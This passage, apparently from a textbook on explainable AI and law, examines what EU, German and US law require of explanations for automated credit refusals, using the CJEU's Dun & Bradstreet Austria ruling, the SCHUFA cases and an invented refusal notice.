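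Group comparisons can also miss an unfair rule that nobody thought to look for, as the example of the red sports car showed. Leslie therefore says that a team should choose a more transparent model if the one it is considering uses social or demographic data and is too complex for people to confirm that its inferences are not discriminatory. This is stricter than design publicity, which would let the bank keep the model and publish its results. The stricter rule seems right for loans, at least while readable models are nearly as accurate as the alternatives.

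Justifying one person's result also requires an accurate account of what produced it. A French master's programme could publish its goals, criteria and the number of people it admits, and all of these could be defensible. Its justification to the future notary would still be false if it told her that it had weighed her internships and career plans when it had looked only at her grades.

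## Checking an explanation against the law

The law requires lenders in the EU and the United States to give refused applicants certain information, and recent judgments describe in some detail what an explanation has to contain. The leading case, heard by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, arose from a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

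The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic of its assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

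D&B had told CK very little. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". According to that information, her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that D&B had broken EU data protection law. The ruling was final, but Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to court herself to have it enforced. The Viennese court that heard her case asked an expert what D&B should have to supply, and the expert listed:

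- the personal data D&B had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

The Viennese court then asked the CJEU what the law required, and the CJEU answered on 27 February 2025.

### What the Court requires

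The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes a long academic dispute over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the words appear only in its preamble. The CJEU ended much of that dispute by holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case.

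The Court reasoned that people need an explanation to use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. That article lets them give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. We can turn the judgment into five questions for checking any letter that explains a decision.

1. Does it describe how the system actually reached this result?
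2. Can the person tell which of their data the system used, and how?
3. Is it concise and in plain language?
4. Does it account for any gap between what the company has told the person and what the system did?
5. Could the person use it to challenge the decision?

The first comes from the Court's phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A loan officer who searches the file for an acceptable reason after seeing the score would fail it, even if the reason was good. Surrogates also have difficulty meeting it, because they describe a procedure that the bank didn't apply.

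The second question is slightly stricter than one passage of the judgment, which requires only that people understand *which* of their data were used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, since a list of data alone doesn't describe a procedure.

The third question rules out some answers that would be faithful. The Court held that a company can't meet its duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the digitalis program's printout of its own code wouldn't meet the duty. The Court also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A bank may still use a model that nobody can follow, but the bank bears the risk of being unable to explain it.

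The Court also suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the two in letter C, one for the default and one for the low income. The suggestion leaves the decision to the national court and doesn't make every counterfactual acceptable. With the discriminatory model, a letter that gave only the counterfactual about the default would fail the second question, because the applicant couldn't tell that the model had used their address.

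A German regional court went further two months later. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court ordered a credit bureau to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. For our applicant, the score would be 30 without the default and 40 without the low income. Both figures are correct, but a reader might be puzzled that the two facts seem to account for 55 and 45 points, a total of 100, when the whole score was 85. Such a letter needs to explain that the two problems count for more together than separately.

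CK had good reason to doubt D&B's account, and the Viennese court worried that companies could give false information if nobody could check it. The CJEU held that people can check whether their *data* are correct under the general right of access, and that D&B had to explain the difference between the result it reported to CK and the one it actually reached. But the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list or give CK everything she would need to recalculate the score herself. An applicant who receives a short, clear but false explanation may still have no way of finding out that it is false.

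An authority or court is better placed to check an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law because the interests must be weighed in each case.

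### What SCHUFA must disclose about its weightings

The CJEU left open how much a company must reveal about the weight of each factor. Germany's top civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took up this question in October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population.

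In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, Pfitzer (2026) describes the letter that one claimant received in 2023. It contained a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the past year. For each score, the table gave a probability that the claimant would meet his obligations and rated several types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "– –". The probabilities SCHUFA had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

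The Federal Court held that such a letter isn't enough where the duty to explain applies. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against one another. It also has to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It doesn't have to disclose the formula or every step of the calculation. The court rejected SCHUFA's general argument that such explanations would reveal a trade secret.

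These duties are easiest to meet with a simple scorecard, where each factor has a fixed weight. In our loan model, a default adds 30 points for someone with an ordinary income and 55 for someone with a low one, which the bank can still describe in a sentence. If the model had thousands of such combinations, the bank could at best describe how each type of data affected the applicant's score, and it would have to check that description against the model. The ruling gives lenders a practical reason to prefer readable models, whether or not they accept Rudin's arguments for them.

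*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals and that the cases return to the appeal court in Dresden, so the claimants have not yet won. The Federal Court found two of their requests too vague, one for the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and one for information on how meaningful the score was.

Pfitzer reports that the second request also failed because, in the court's view, the GDPR gives people no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. This closely matches the distinction between explanation and justification. SCHUFA must say how it arrived at a score, but Article 15 doesn't require it to show that its method is sound.

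The Federal Court also concluded that SCHUFA owes an explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to deal with the person. The CJEU had ruled in December 2023 that, under this condition, calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA may not have to explain a "base score" that it calculates only for the person's own information.

It would be very hard for a refused customer to prove what happened inside a bank, so the court eased the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sent a score and the company decided against the customer at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Six German appeal courts had required more proof from customers. The lawyer Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, because banks and SCHUFA had long sent complainants back and forth.

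Hubrig, whose title means "Transparency only when it hurts", objects strongly to the other half of the ruling, under which people can learn how the system works only after being refused a loan or a flat. This is a serious drawback, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year would benefit most from knowing the weightings now. They can still ask for their data and correct mistakes before any refusal, but they can't find out which of several correct facts is worth changing first.

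### Three European duties compared

Our bank calculates its own scores, so it doesn't share the duty with a credit bureau. If it lends in the EU, at least three laws apply to its letter.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can get | Explanation or justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A program alone makes a decision that significantly affects the person | Meaningful information about the logic and the consequences | Explanation |
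| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review | Explanation, and in practice a justification if the applicant asks for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with significant effects on the output of a high-risk AI system | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Mostly explanation |

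The laws differ most in how they treat human involvement. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR chiefly concerns decisions that a program makes alone, but under the 2023 ruling a score can count as the decision if the person who formally decides relies on it heavily. A bank that has a loan officer approve each refusal may therefore still be covered. If the officer really assesses the file without having seen the score, the refusal would probably fall outside this part of the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive is harder to avoid because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

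The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, through national laws. In Germany, the bill that implemented the directive also added a rule on credit scoring, section 37a, to the data protection act, and this came into force the same day. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, had complained about the bill's ban on using address data, which allowed no exceptions. Such a ban requires a lender to stop using an applicant's neighbourhood in its model, whereas a duty to explain would let the lender disclose that use and continue.

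The date for the AI Act is less clear. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on their definition of high risk, so a bank should check the current amended text before it tells an applicant whether the right is available. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may add little for loans but could matter more for a job or a university place, where a person makes the decision after seeing a system's ranking and the GDPR's narrower wording may not apply.

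None of these provisions expressly requires a lender to show that its rule is a good one, but the right to contest a decision indirectly creates a duty to justify it. If the applicant replies that illness caused the default, the staff member reviewing the case has to decide whether the illness should matter, and can't do so by repeating how the model works.

Official guidance sometimes mixes explanation with justification. State and colleagues quote an example from guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted under the GDPR, in which a lender refuses a loan. The lender says that scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it regularly tests its methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. Both statements are justifications. The same guidelines also require the lender to explain the score and its rationale, but a careless lender could easily copy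 the reassuring sentences and leave out the explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to state their specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

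This rule requires an explanation and, like the CJEU's, prohibits invented reasons, but it requires much less detail. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted. A lender could therefore satisfy American law by writing "Delinquent credit obligations; insufficient income." Our applicant would learn which facts mattered, but not that changing either one would have been enough for approval.

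The commentary also offers lenders two ways to choose the principal reasons. They can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants, so they again have to choose a reference. Among people our loan model approves, those closest to the limit have a recent default and an ordinary income. Compared with them, our applicant falls short only on income, so a lender that applied the first method mechanically could leave out the default. The commentary also forbids leaving out any principal reason, so a lender whose model combines factors in this way can't rely on one comparison.

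In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a standard checklist if that reason didn't reflect the actual basis for the decision. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. This removed its interpretation of the law but didn't change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that gives false reasons because its model is hard to explain is therefore still taking a legal risk, though the Bureau may be less likely to pursue it.

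Some states have tried to extend such duties beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered loans, jobs, housing, insurance and other important decisions. It would have required organisations to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far an AI system contributed to it, and to let them correct their data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law and then passed a new statute in 2026, so organisations there should work from the 2026 text rather than the many summaries of the earlier law.

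### Whether real explanations would pass

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge the kinds of explanation that computer scientists produce. They invented a case in which a bank's automated system refuses credit, and showed the experts several explanations of the bank's model. These included Shapley values and contrastive explanations, which show similar applicants who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

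The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights, which is also how the CJEU reasoned.

Nine experts can't represent the legal profession, and their opinions aren't court rulings. But they all worked on law and AI, and they saw the explanations more or less as the methods produce them. If they struggled, a loan applicant would probably do worse. The study suggests that a bank could use a chart of Shapley values to help write a letter explaining its decision, but that the chart can't replace the letter.

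The experts were also concerned that a lender and an applicant may want different things from an explanation. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) make a similar point about organisations in general, which have little incentive to give people information that could be used against them. They distinguish *legally informative* content, which tells people about their rights, from *legally actionable* content, which isn't about law but could serve as evidence. In a refusal letter, "You can ask a member of staff to review this decision" is legally informative, while "Our records show a default in March 2026" is legally actionable because the applicant may be able to prove that the default never happened. Most methods of explaining a model produce neither kind of content.

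Mansi and colleagues also cite research in which judges didn't find counterfactual explanations intuitive or very helpful for understanding a case. This fits poorly with the CJEU's suggestion. A counterfactual may help the applicant, who wants to know what to change, more than it helps a judge, who wants to know whether the lender broke a rule.

Audits of real refusal letters would be better evidence than either study, but they seem to be rare. The closest is vzbv's report on complaints about how transparent and understandable SCHUFA's new score is. SCHUFA began introducing it in spring 2026 and promotes it as more transparent, with twelve criteria. Complaints can reveal what confuses people but not how common the confusion is, because people who understood their score or gave up on it don't complain.

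The few real explanations in the court files are poor. D&B told CK that her credit was good and that it had weighted her data equally. SCHUFA's letters gave its claimants plenty of figures but no way to interpret them. Cases that reach court are likely to be worse than average, so we can't use them to estimate how many letters fail. But they show that an explanation can fail by saying too little or by giving a lot of information that explains nothing.

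### Marking up a refusal notice

This notice is invented but looks familiar, and our bank might have sent it to the applicant with a recent default and a low income. The numbers in the right-hand column refer to the five questions drawn from the CJEU's judgment.

| Sentence in the notice | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan." | Fails 1. It suggests that a person considered the application, when a program decided alone. |
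| "Our system gives equal weight to all the information in your file." | Fails 1. A default adds more points than a low income, and an address adds none. |
| "The main factors were your payment history and your income." | Partly passes 2. The factors are right, but the applicant can't tell which payment or what income the bank has on file, or how they counted. |
| "Your record with us remains in good standing." | Fails 4. If the record is good, the bank has to explain why the score was not. |
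| "We cannot give details, because our scoring method is a trade secret." | Not a valid refusal. The bank would have to submit the details to the authority or a court. |
| "We test our system regularly to make sure that it is fair." | A justification. It may be true, but it answers none of the five questions. |

The notice easily passes the third question because it is short and plain, which may be why nobody at the bank noticed its other problems. It fails the fifth because it doesn't give the applicant anything to dispute or anyone to write to.

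A notice that did better might read like this:

"We have refused your application for a loan. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff took part.

The program gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and we refuse applications that score above 50. You scored 85. Everyone starts with 10 points. You received 30 more because our records show that you defaulted on a phone bill in March 2026, 20 more because your salary of €17,000 is below the €20,000 we require for a normal rating, and 25 more because both apply to you. The program used no other information about you.

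You would have scored 30 without the default, or 40 with a salary of €20,000 or more. Either change alone would have led us to approve the loan.

"If any of this is wrong, or you think we should consider something else, you can send us any evidence you have and ask a member of staff to review the decision. You can also ask for a copy of your data, or complain to the data protection authority."

This notice is longer than letter C, mainly because it includes the weightings. Letter C would satisfy the CJEU's suggestion about counterfactuals, but after the SCHUFA ruling it would be risky for a German lender to leave the weightings out. The points here don't mislead as the Shapley values in letter A did. A reader who subtracts the 20 points for low income and the 25 for having both problems gets 40, which matches the model's result. Some readers will forget the 25, so the notice also states the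 two results. The bank would still need to test the new version on readers, because the law requires it to be intelligible and the bank's lawyers are poor judges of that.

If the model were complex, the bank couldn't list the points so neatly. It could replace the list with a tested statement of how much each type of data raised or lowered this score, add that the amounts would differ for another applicant, and keep the rest of the explanation.

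The notice contains no justification, and the five questions don't require one. But an applicant who asks for a review may well want to know why a salary of €17,000 should count against them, so the reviewer needs to have an answer ready.

The sentence the applicant is least able to check is "The program used no other information about you". It would also cause the most trouble for a bank that used the discriminatory model. If the bank had to state all the data its program used, it would have to either admit that it counted the address or lie in writing. A data protection authority with access to the model could check whether the statement was true.
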